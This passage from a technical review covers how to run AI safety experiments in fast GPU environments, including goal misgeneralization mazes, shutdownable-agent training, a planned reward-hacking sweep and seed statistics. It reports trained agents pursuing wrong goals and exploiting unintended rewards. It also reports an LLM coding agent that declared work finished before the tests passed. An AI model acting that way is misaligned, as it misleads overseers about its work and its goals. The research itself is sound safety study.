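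This waste does not always make a port slow. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Seth Karten, Rahul Dev Appapogu and Chi Jin describe a JAX version of Pokémon battles that computes the effects of all 1,370 moves at every step, whichever move the player chose, and still simulates 500 million steps per second. The waste does increase compile time, to 45 seconds, and GPU memory use, to about 28 GB for 65,000 copies.

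### Translation by coding agents

Porting an environment of that size by hand can take months. Karten and colleagues used a coding agent based on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, one of Google's cheaper models. For each module, a person gives the agent the original code, the constraints of the new language and a list of the functions the module must provide. The agent writes the translation and its first tests. People designed the overall test structure but wrote none of the environment code.

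The tests come in four stages:

1. The agent tests each component separately. For a simulated robot, for example, it checks that the mass matrix is symmetric, as physics requires.
2. It combines the components and tests how they interact.
3. It plays 100 full episodes in both versions with the same seeds and actions, and compares every observation, reward and ending. Games have to match exactly, and the robot to within 0.001.
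4. The researchers train a policy in each version and test it in both.

When a test fails, the agent repairs the code and tries again. If the failure appears in the third or fourth stage, the agent also adds component tests aimed at the cause.

The team translated five environments. HalfCheetah is a two-legged running robot.

| Environment | Translation | Agent cost | Steps per second, before | Steps per second, after | Speed measured |
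|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Boy emulator | C and Python to Rust | $0.43 | 9,900 | 14,500 | Training |
| Pokémon battles | TypeScript to JAX | about $6 | 681 | 15.2 million | Training |
| HalfCheetah | MuJoCo to JAX | $3.26 | 1.6 million (MJX) | 1.66 million | Simulation |
| Pokémon card game | Python to JAX | $4.98 | 23,000 | 153,000 | Training |
| Pong | C to JAX | $0.05 | 854,000 | 35.5 million | Training |

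How much speed a rewrite gains depends heavily on the original. The original Pokémon environment is a web server for people playing online, which explains most of the 22,000-fold speed-up. The Game Boy emulator stayed on the CPU and trained only 1.5 times as fast. The HalfCheetah rewrite only matched the speed of MJX, which Google's engineers had already optimized.

The costs cover only the agent's fees, and the Pokémon figure is extrapolated from five of about 30 modules. At the $75 an hour assumed earlier for staff time, $6 pays for about five minutes of a researcher's work, so designing and checking the tests probably costs far more than the translation. The fourth stage also requires training in the slow original environment, where ten runs of ten million steps would take about 41 hours at 681 steps per second.

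#### Which errors the tests caught

In the Pokémon translation, component tests caught 68% of the bugs, interaction tests 24% and full episodes the remaining 8%. In the card game, the agent at first used rules from a different trading card game, and component tests and a check of the rules revealed the mistake.

HalfCheetah shows why the early stages are useful. When the agent had only full episodes to compare, it went through 42 rounds of repairs without producing a working robot. It could detect that the motion was wrong but could not trace the error to causes such as a Coriolis force with the wrong sign. When it also had component tests, it finished in five rounds. On Pong, which has much simpler rules, full episodes were enough. This comparison covers only two environments, but it fits what a programmer would expect.

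Stronger models may need fewer attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 translated HalfCheetah in 6 rounds, compared with 20 for the Gemini model.

Climate scientists translate old Fortran code to JAX in a similar way. In *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026), an LLM agent translates a land model one module at a time, and each module has to reproduce recorded Fortran outputs to within one part in 10,000. The agent tended to declare the work finished too early, so the team ran it in a loop that restarts it until every test passes or a module needs human help. The workflow in *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) repeats all the tests after any change made for speed. A researcher porting an environment should also repeat the tests after each optimization, because it can introduce new errors.

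#### Pong and the difference between simulation and training speed

Karten and colleagues translated Pong into Rust and JAX and measured each version's speed in steps per second, with and without an agent.

| Test | C on CPU | Rust on CPU | JAX on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves, no network | 60 million | 122 million | 275 million |
| A network chooses the moves | 4.5 million | 4.5 million | 140 million |
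| Full PPO training | 854,000 | 855,000 | 35.5 million |

The Rust environment is twice as fast as the C one, but training with it is almost no faster. At 60 million steps per second, the C environment takes up only about 1.4% of the training time, so a faster environment could save very little. The JAX version trains 42 times as fast because the whole training loop, including the network, runs as one compiled program on the GPU.

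But the JAX figures look too high. The network has about two million weights, and each step requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. At 140 million steps per second, that is 560 trillion operations per second, about five times what the RTX 5090 used in the test can do in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Lower precision or a different way of counting steps might explain the gap. A planner should time the training loop on their own hardware before relying on the 42-fold figure.

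### Checks that a port should pass

#### Step-by-step agreement

The most direct way to check a rewritten environment against the original is to give both the same state and action and compare what they return. The two versions usually generate different random numbers from the same seed, so the tester has to record the random choices in one and feed them to the other. In a physics simulation, tiny rounding differences grow over an episode, so it helps to reset both versions to the same state before each comparison.

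Random play rarely reaches the situations a safety experiment depends on. Karten and colleagues note that a stronger policy may reach states their tests never visited. The tester should therefore add distinguishing levels and examples of the unwanted behaviour by hand. In the keys-and-chests maze, the tester would add levels with three keys and levels with ten, including some where the agent picks up every key.

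A port that only imitates the original can't match it step by step. Delfosse and colleagues wrote JAXtari's games from scratch and do not claim exact equivalence. One language-model agent extracted each game's rules from manuals, and a second compared them with the code. People then played both versions side by side. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo from ice blocks, the second agent found an undocumented rule in the JAX code. Reversing the ice normally removes a block, but not once the igloo is complete. A person confirmed that the original game has the same rule.

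#### Agreement of learning curves

Two versions can agree on thousands of test steps and still produce different agents, so the next check is to train agents in both with the same algorithm and settings. Delfosse and colleagues did this for 15 games with three seeds. They describe the training curves as comparable, with final scores of the same order of magnitude, a loose standard that allows one version to score several times as much as the other. Their observation that agents find the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo is more useful for safety work. A researcher could test this properly by comparing how often the shortcuts appear in each version.

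#### Transfer of a trained policy

The last check is to take a policy trained in one version, run it in the other, and compare the scores. Karten and colleagues use an equivalence test, which passes only if there is enough evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it can fail to detect a difference simply because there is too little data.

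They report that all five environments pass, but the HalfCheetah result does not fit their own numbers. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in MJX. The difference of 107 exceeds the margin of 100, so this comparison should have failed.

Policies can transfer perfectly between two versions of an environment even when training in one version produces stronger policies than training in the other. Pokémon policies trained on the original server won 31.3% of their games in both versions, while policies trained in the JAX version won 40.6% in both. Karten and colleagues describe the learning curves as matched and do not explain the difference in win rates. For a study of how often training produces a bad policy, this difference would matter more than the successful transfer.

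#### A worked case: CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium

Tomilin and colleagues compared CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium on Ant Velocity, a task in which a four-legged robot incurs a cost at each step on which it exceeds 2.62 metres per second. In each benchmark they trained PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the penalty for cost when the agent is over its budget and lowers it when the agent is under. They used ten seeds, two million steps and a cost budget of 25 per episode in both benchmarks.

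Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around 25. The agreement on reward is more informative than the agreement on cost, because the algorithm pushes the cost towards 25 in any simulator where it works.

The training curves levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. Agents in CRAX also exceeded the cost budget by less during training. These differences might not affect a study that only uses the final policy, but a study of safe exploration, which counts violations during learning, could reach different conclusions in the two benchmarks.

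The comparison cannot show whether the simulator caused these differences. The two engines handle contacts differently, but the two PPO programs also differ in network size, optimizer settings, and how they limit the robot's actions. Tomilin and colleagues say the different action limits are why rewards started near −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. They call the comparison a sanity check and do not claim that the versions match step for step.

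Training with the same PPO-Lagrangian program in both simulators would remove most of this ambiguity. A wrapper like Jaxnasium's could run Safety-Gymnasium from JAX code, with an adapter to pass along the separate cost signal. At Safety-Gymnasium's measured speeds, simulating ten runs of two million steps each would take less than two hours.

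## Sweeping over training conditions: an experiment on goal misgeneralization

With a working environment, a researcher can train agents under many conditions and see which ones produce a failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for goal misgeneralization. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the wrong goal from the intended one, and tried five training methods at each setting. Their main experiment took about 880 training runs of 40 to 110 minutes each. Three years earlier, one run of a similar experiment took more than a day.

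### The earlier experiments in Procgen

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified several games from Procgen, a suite of randomly generated arcade-style games. When they moved the coin in CoinRun away from its usual place, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese moved. Another agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

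The same behaviour can fit more than one wrong goal. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right, or to reach the wall at the end of the level. To test which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, which predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part of the agent that chooses actions.

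The team also ran a small sweep. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. Changing the maze agent's behavior took more variation. It kept heading for the corner until the region around the corner where the cheese could appear was quite large. The team did not try shares below 2% in CoinRun, so it remained unclear how rare levels with a randomly placed coin could be before the failure returned.

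In Procgen, each run of 200 million steps took about 30 hours on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, at about 1,850 steps per second. Answering that question with a sweep of 100 agents would have occupied one V100 for four months.

### Regret and the two theorems

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over the training levels, where return is the total reward in an episode, with later rewards counting for slightly less. That average can hide failures in rare levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also studied training based on regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

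G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V(π; θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, under the intended goal. Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1. An agent that goes to the corner and stays there has a regret of 0 if the cheese is in the corner and close to 1 if it is elsewhere.

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels Λ that gives the current policy the most regret, and the agent learns to make this worst case as small as possible:

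min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

An adversary facing a corner-seeking agent would move the cheese out of the corner.

The paper has two theorems, one for each kind of training. Both assume that training is imperfect but finds a policy within a small distance ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels, and C is the shortfall in return used earlier to define them.

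**Theorem 1, on average return.** If α ≤ ε, some policy π is within ε of the best average return in training, is optimal for the wrong goal in deployment, and satisfies

V(π; deployment) < best possible V in deployment − βC

If a policy fails completely on a share α of the training levels, its average falls by at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. In deployment, the same policy loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

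**Theorem 2, on minimax regret.** Every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum satisfies

V(π; deployment) ≥ best possible V in deployment − ε

A policy that sees the whole level could in principle play every level optimally, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one in deployment.

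Theorem 1 shows only that a bad policy can appear nearly optimal. Finding out whether training produces one takes an experiment, because the answer depends on which goals the network learns most easily. Theorem 2 makes two demanding assumptions, that the adversary can produce every kind of level that could matter and that the reward is correct in the rare levels the adversary finds.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see the whole level, because even the best policy may then have some regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes how, once the agent reaches this unavoidable regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, and learning stalls on the others. This problem does not arise in the experiment's three mazes, because the agent sees each one in full.

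### Three mazes and five training methods

Each task takes place on a 13-by-13 grid with random walls, and all three are JAX versions of ideas that Langosco and colleagues had tested in Procgen.

| Task | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
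| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The share α took eleven values: 0, nine values from 0.00001 to 0.1, and 1. A run of 200 million steps has about 6,100 rounds of data collection, each with 256 copies of the maze. If every copy gets a new level each round, the agent sees about 1.6 million levels. At the smallest positive share, only about 16 of them are distinguishing.

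Domain randomization, the standard method, draws new levels at random with the chosen α and trains on them. The other methods are forms of unsupervised environment design, in which an adversary program selects levels with high regret.

The simpler adversary is robust prioritized level replay (PLR), which keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels. Some of the time it draws new levels, lets the agent play them without learning, and adds those with the highest estimated regret to the buffer. The rest of the time it trains the agent on levels from the buffer. PLR can repeat a rare level many times, but only after drawing it.

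ACCEL also edits the levels. After the agent trains on some levels from the buffer, ACCEL makes 12 small random changes to each and keeps the edited levels with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In Cheese in the Corner, for instance, they could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but could not move the cheese. ACCEL could still make many variants of each distinguishing level it found.

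Both adversaries need to know the best possible return in order to calculate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of finding it:

- The sampled estimate uses the highest return that any version of the agent has achieved in that level so far. It works in any environment but can be too low.
- The exact calculation solves the maze. For the cheese tasks, it finds the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests.

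The exact calculation is practical only because the mazes are small. It stands in for the better estimates researchers may have in future. Each of the two adversaries is used with two estimates, which gives four methods, and domain randomization is the fifth.

### Where each method failed

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, domain randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

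The adversarial methods usually worked at lower shares. In Cheese in the Corner, all four worked at 1%, and some worked at even lower shares. ACCEL with the exact calculation was the most reliable, working in all three tasks at every positive share tested, even one level in 100,000. PLR with the sampled estimate was generally the weakest. In nearly every case, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, which helps explain the improvement.

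The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomization. Suppose the best policy can open three chests in a level, for a return of about 3, but the agent has never opened more than one there. If the current agent opens one, its estimated regret is 0, but its true regret is about 2. The adversary may then discard the level, although training on it could improve the agent. Such errors are likely in this task because chests are scarce in distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely opens many by chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL was more vulnerable to these errors than PLR because it had greater freedom to choose levels.

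#### Ruling out incapacity

Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked in two ways whether agents with low returns on distinguishing levels could still reach a goal. They first tested the agents on ordinary levels, where pursuing either goal leads to much the same behaviour, and found high returns. They then scored each agent's behaviour on distinguishing levels against the wrong goal. These scores were high where scores for the intended goal were low, so the agents were still finding their way to the corner or the dish.

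Keys and Chests has no equally clear measure of whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, so the team counted the keys an agent was carrying. An agent can use at most three keys in a distinguishing level. One group of agents, trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests, did show a loss of ability and performed poorly on levels with three keys and ten chests.

Langosco and colleagues had proposed a more formal test. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent were pursuing some goal with the path's probability if the agent were following a fixed rule for reacting to nearby cells. On artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a 0.9999 probability that the agent was pursuing a goal when the path led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when the path wandered after starting in an unfamiliar place. But the test requires a list of possible goals, and the calculation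 soon becomes impractical in larger environments. Scoring agents on one suspected wrong goal takes much less computation, but it can miss a wrong goal that nobody thought of.

#### How much the thresholds depend on the setup

Additional experiments suggest that the 10% and 1% thresholds are specific to these tasks and settings. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent observes a stack of grids, one showing the cheese and six identical ones showing the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the dish to encourage the agent to follow it and produce a clearer failure. With only one grid for the dish, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even at small shares.

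Longer training is a partial remedy. In Cheese on a Dish with a share of 0.1%, agents trained by domain randomization gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring them to the level most adversarial methods reached in 200 million. Stopping training early will therefore give a higher threshold.

Another experiment tested an adversary that minimizes the agent's return instead of maximizing its regret. The easiest way to minimize return is to choose mazes that no agent can solve. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in the adversary's buffer had unreachable cheese for most values of α, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents did badly everywhere. Maximizing regret avoids this problem because the best possible return in an unsolvable maze is zero, so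 its regret is also zero.

Finally, the team allowed ACCEL to move the cheese, so it could create its own distinguishing levels. It then prevented goal misgeneralization even when the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. This works when the researcher already suspects that the cheese's position matters and lets ACCEL change it. It helps less with a wrong goal the researcher doesn't suspect if the available edits can't separate that goal from the intended one.

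### What the experiment cost

Each run used one A100. In the two cheese tasks, domain randomization took about 40 minutes and the adversarial methods about 80. Runs in Keys and Chests had twice as many steps, 400 million, and took about 60 and 110 minutes respectively. The adversarial methods take longer because they also play levels to estimate regret, without learning from them.

These times make it possible to rebuild the bill. With eleven shares, the main grid has the following runs:

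| Task | Seeds | Domain randomization | Adversarial methods | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | 88 runs | 352 runs | 528 |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | 33 runs | 132 runs | 198 |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | 55 runs | 220 runs | 458 |
| Total | | 176 runs | 704 runs | 1,184 |

The total is close to the 1,200 GPU-hours that Abdel Sadek and colleagues report for their main results. Additional experiments bring the whole study to about 3,900 GPU-hours. The largest of these, which tested different ways of editing levels, took as long as the main grid.

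At $1.35 an hour, the A100 price used earlier, single runs cost between 90 cents and about $2.50. The main grid costs about $1,600 and the whole study about $5,200. One A100 would need 50 days to run the main grid, while eight would finish it in a week. These figures exclude the work of writing and testing the mazes, and any runs the team did not report.

A run of 200 million steps in 40 minutes averages about 83,000 steps per second, 45 times the speed of the Procgen runs. Part of the speedup comes from the newer GPU and from observations much simpler than Procgen's images. At the older speed, the main grid would take about 35,000 hours, or four years on one V100, even if the adversarial methods took no longer than domain randomization. A laboratory with a large cluster could still have run the grid. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they used JAX partly because it made custom level generation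 and analysis easier.

### What a smaller grid would have missed

Suppose the team could do only a tenth of the main grid, or about 88 runs. Three tasks, five methods and eleven shares make 165 combinations, so the team could not train even one agent for each. It would have to drop some combinations, and its choice would determine which findings were lost.

| Design with 90 runs | What it could still show | What it would lose |
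|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner only, five methods, six shares, three seeds | The adversarial methods work at lower shares than domain randomization | The different threshold in Cheese on a Dish, and the failure of ACCEL in Keys and Chests |
| Three tasks, five methods, six shares, one seed | A rough threshold for each task | Any measure of how much agents vary by chance, and so most comparisons between similar methods |
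| Three tasks, domain randomization and one adversarial method, five shares, three seeds | Whether that one method helps in each task | The separate effects of the adversary and the regret estimate |

The third design is the most likely to mislead, because the team's conclusion would have depended on which version of ACCEL they chose. With the exact regret calculation, ACCEL worked at every positive share in every task, but with the sampled estimate it could do worse than using no special method. The team had to run both versions to trace the problem to the regret estimate.

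In any of these designs, agents trained with no distinguishing levels would learn the wrong goal, and agents trained with many of them mostly would not. Langosco and colleagues had already shown this basic result with runs that took 30 hours each. The faster runs mainly helped to locate the thresholds and to show when a promising remedy fails.

Many of the 880 runs were at shares where the outcome was clear, and extra seeds there added little. A researcher with little money could instead run the experiment in two stages, first training one agent at each of a few widely spaced shares to find roughly where behaviour changes, then putting most of the remaining runs close to that point. Because one unusual agent could make the first stage misleading, it is worth repeating any surprising result before starting the second.

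### Other sweeps in small environments

#### Social dilemmas

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi et al., 2025) provides nine GPU-native environments for studying social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if all of them do. In one environment, Clean Up, agents earn reward by collecting apples, but the apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a polluted river. On a machine with 14 CPUs and one A100, training ran at least 50 times faster than with the baseline programs for Melting Pot, an older CPU suite.

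Guo and colleagues varied how much of its reward each agent shares. An agent keeps a proportion s and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so it learns from

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

With two agents and s = 2/3, each agent values the other's reward half as much as its own. The team trained agents at ratios of one quarter, one half and three quarters, and with fully individual and fully common rewards. These five settings across nine environments would make 45 conditions, or 450 runs with ten seeds per condition.

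SocialJax also measures cooperation directly, for example by counting how many river tiles the agents clean. It is a benchmark, so its experiments mainly show that the environments and algorithms work. A safety study could use the same settings to find how much sharing is needed before agents stop exploiting one another, and whether that amount differs between environments.

#### Shutdown

In a second line of work, researchers train agents not to resist shutdown. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that an agent should prefer one course of action to another only when both last equally long. Such an agent would try to do well in the time available but would not give anything up to get more time. They propose a reward that discourages an agent from always choosing the same episode length but still encourages it to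 pursue its goal well within each length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained gridworld agents with two algorithms, PPO and A2C, using either the new reward or an ordinary one. On gridworlds kept for testing, agents trained with the new reward pursued their goals 11% better with PPO and 17% better with A2C than those trained with the ordinary reward. They also continued to choose between episode lengths at random. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the agents came close to the best possible scores for usefulness and neutrality, where neutrality means showing no tendency to make episodes longer or shorter.

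As with the mazes, one score would not be enough, because an agent that acts at random might be neutral but useless, and one that always prolongs its episode might be very useful but unsafe.

#### Reward hacking

The same kind of sweep would suit reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to earn reward that its designers did not intend. A researcher could add an unintended source of reward to one of the 2017 safety gridworlds, vary the size of that reward over ten values, and train 20 agents at each value. Counting the agents that exploit it would show whether the behaviour appears gradually or all at once as the reward grows. If the 200 runs cost 90 cents each, like the shortest maze runs, the total would be $180.

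#### How goals form during training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects the goals it pursues later. They trained 298 agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and gave some of them a second stage of training with a different object, such as a black ring. Some agents also trained with a distracting object in the maze.

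To find out what each agent had learned, Brown and Young placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects for 100 episodes each. They also recorded how often the agent reached neither object before time ran out, which helps distinguish an unusual preference from a failure to navigate.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices left out of the calculation, correctly for about 90% of pairs. Agents generally paid more attention to shape than to colour, and the cross was the most attractive shape. The maze agent, by contrast, preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so a preference for colour or shape in one experiment may not hold in another.

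Agents often kept their goals from the first stage through the second, even when those goals no longer brought any reward. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new object's other feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with different preferences. Brown and Young also built a simple model with a few variables that change during training. It predicted the agents' choices well, including for kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

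This sweep took little compute, mainly because its runs were short. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, so training 298 agents took at most 1.8 billion steps, the same number as nine runs of Cheese in the Corner. Testing could take almost as many, with about 8.2 million episodes of up to 200 steps each. A compute estimate that covers only training could therefore leave out nearly half of the simulation.

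Brown and Young used their runs to cover many training histories instead of repeating a few. In the experiments without distracting objects, each of the 108 agents had a different history. A pattern that appears across dozens of agents is unlikely to come from one lucky run, but any single agent might have had different preferences with another seed.

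## How many seeds to run and how to report the result

In the maze experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained three, five or eight agents under each condition. They wanted to learn what each training method tends to produce, so each training run counts as one sample. Testing one agent in ten thousand mazes shows precisely how that agent behaves, but it is still only one sample from the method.

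### More seeds or more test episodes

Chance affects the result in two ways. Training with another seed produces a different agent, and the same agent does better in some test episodes than in others. If a researcher trains *n* agents and tests each in *m* episodes, then

variance of the average = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × m)

Here B is the variance between agents trained with different seeds, and W is the variance between episodes of a single agent. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term.

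Suppose agents go to the wrong corner in half of all episodes on average, and this rate varies between agents with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then B is 0.01 and W is about 0.24. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the average, comes out as follows:

| Seeds | Episodes per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 4.5 points |
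| 20 | 100 | 2.5 points |

Running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the error by a tenth, while running four times as many seeds halves it. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive a similar result for image models, where a larger test set reduces the noise from individual images but only more runs reduce the noise from differences between runs.

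Measurements from a small gridworld are consistent with this. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 30 agents with memory and 30 without to find and pick up a red ball, then tested each agent three more times. Detecting a 5-point difference in success between the two kinds would take 43 seeds with one test per agent and 36 with three. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 32 seeds even with unlimited testing.

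Extra testing helps much more when each agent gets a yes-or-no label. Reveron-Fonseca also labeled each agent by whether it had "acquired" the task, meaning that its success rate passed a threshold twice in a row. Replaying the saved agents changed this label for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Using three tests instead of one cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquired the task from 93 to 46. Safety researchers often need such labels, for example to count corner-seekers. If an agent counts as a corner-seeker when it goes to the corner in at least half of the test mazes, an agent with a true rate of 60% has a 13% chance of being mislabeled after 20 mazes, but well under 1% after 200.

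The choice of test levels adds a third source of error. When every agent faces the same 64 mazes, an unusually hard set affects both methods and largely cancels out of the comparison, but it still skews estimates of success on mazes in general. For the agents without memory, sampling only 64 mazes added so much uncertainty that no number of seeds could have pinned down their average success on new mazes to within 5 points. The remedy is to test on more mazes, which takes far less compute than more training runs.

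### Intervals for an average score

For a score such as average reward, the usual 95% confidence interval is the t-interval:

average ± t × s ÷ √n

where *s* is the standard deviation of the runs' scores and *t* is a multiplier that allows for the error in *s* itself. With few runs, that error is large.

| Seeds | Multiplier t | Half-width of the interval, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 |
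| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.5 |

Adding a third seed helps most, narrowing the interval by almost three quarters. Each later seed narrows it less, but going from 5 seeds to 20 still cuts it by more than half.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the 95% interval narrows with more seeds on CRAX, their robot benchmark. They trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest version of all eight tasks. Averaged over algorithms and over reward and cost, the interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean at two seeds, 40% at three and 22% at five. They describe the gains after five seeds as small, and they chose ten for their main results. But the later gains may matter most to a researcher comparing two similar algorithms, since a half-width of 22% will hide any modest difference.

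The average also hides large differences between tasks. At ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three harder ones. The 30% figure for ten seeds comes from the appendix, whereas the main text gives 30% for the hardest tasks at 20 seeds. Tomilin and colleagues attribute these wide intervals to agents that occasionally fail to learn anything useful.

On two tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar scores. If scores followed a bell curve, this would happen less than 4% of the time for any one algorithm. Occasional failures make it far more likely. If one run in ten fails, all three runs will succeed 73% of the time, and the researcher will see three similar scores and a narrow interval.

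#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean score without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The researcher draws *n* scores at random from the *n* observed ones, allowing repeats, and takes their average. The researcher repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running these experiments, recommends the bootstrap as the default.

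But the bootstrap can only resample the scores already collected. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which DQN, a standard algorithm, does very badly in about 5% of runs on a small navigation task. A set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including no bad ones, and then both the t-interval and the bootstrap interval can miss the true average. In this example, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals.

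Other experiments need more seeds. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) checked bootstrap confidence intervals against about 334,000 runs of each of eight algorithms in each of 14 environments. For scores combined across environments, the intervals became reliable only at 10 to 100 seeds per algorithm and environment, depending on how the environments were weighted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reported better results from pooling scores across 26 Atari games and resampling the runs within each game. With ten runs per game, the intervals were about as reliable as intended, but with three they were too narrow.

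#### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the ordinary average when a few scores are extreme, so it needs fewer runs. The interquartile mean suits comparisons of typical performance over many games.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for a safety study. If 4 of 20 agents learn to walk into lava, it discards the five lowest scores, including all four of theirs. This matters in practice because *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports rare, severe failures of DQN in nearly every environment tested. On a task with a cliff, some agents always jumped off immediately.

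A tolerance interval accounts for such agents. It estimates the range that contains, say, 90% of the agents a method produces, and it does not shrink towards a point as you add runs. Whatever the distribution of results, the range from the worst to the best of 46 runs covers at least 90% of future agents, with 95% confidence.

### When training produces two kinds of agent

Looking at individual runs is useful when failures are rare, and also when both success and failure are common. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran DQN 250 times on Cartpole. About 70% of the runs scored near 20, no better than random play, and about 30% scored near 250. The average is about 89, a score that almost no agent gets. About a third of the time, a researcher who ran three seeds would see only failures and conclude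 that DQN cannot learn the task.

When outcomes form two clusters, a change to the training method may alter how many agents fall into each cluster without changing the outcomes within either. This happened on the navigation task from the bootstrap example, where runs clustered near −600 and −200. Smaller learning steps made good runs more common but no better. The average rises in such a case, but a reader would probably think every agent had improved a little. The share of good runs describes the change more accurately.

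A histogram that pools all the test episodes can also mislead, because two peaks can appear either when each agent's behavior varies between episodes or when agents differ from one another. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each and recorded 100 games per agent. In Q\*bert, individual agents trained with A2C sometimes scored high and sometimes low. In Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when the team pooled the scores of different agents. The difference matters for safety. If every agent misbehaves in a tenth of its episodes, testing any one of them will reveal the problem. But a developer could miss it if a tenth of the agents misbehave all the time, by testing one good agent thoroughly, then retraining with a new seed and deploying a bad one. A plot with one dot per agent, showing how often that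 agent misbehaves, separates the two cases.

### Behaviours that appear in only some runs

When agents fall into two groups, the natural result to report is the share of bad runs, with an interval. If no run is bad, the t-interval and the bootstrap fail because both give an interval from 0% to 0%, even with only three seeds. The bootstrap does this because every resample also contains no bad runs.

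The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Jordan and colleagues use for their own failure rates, avoids this. Its upper limit is the highest true rate at which so few bad runs would still turn up 2.5% of the time. With no bad runs among *n*, that is

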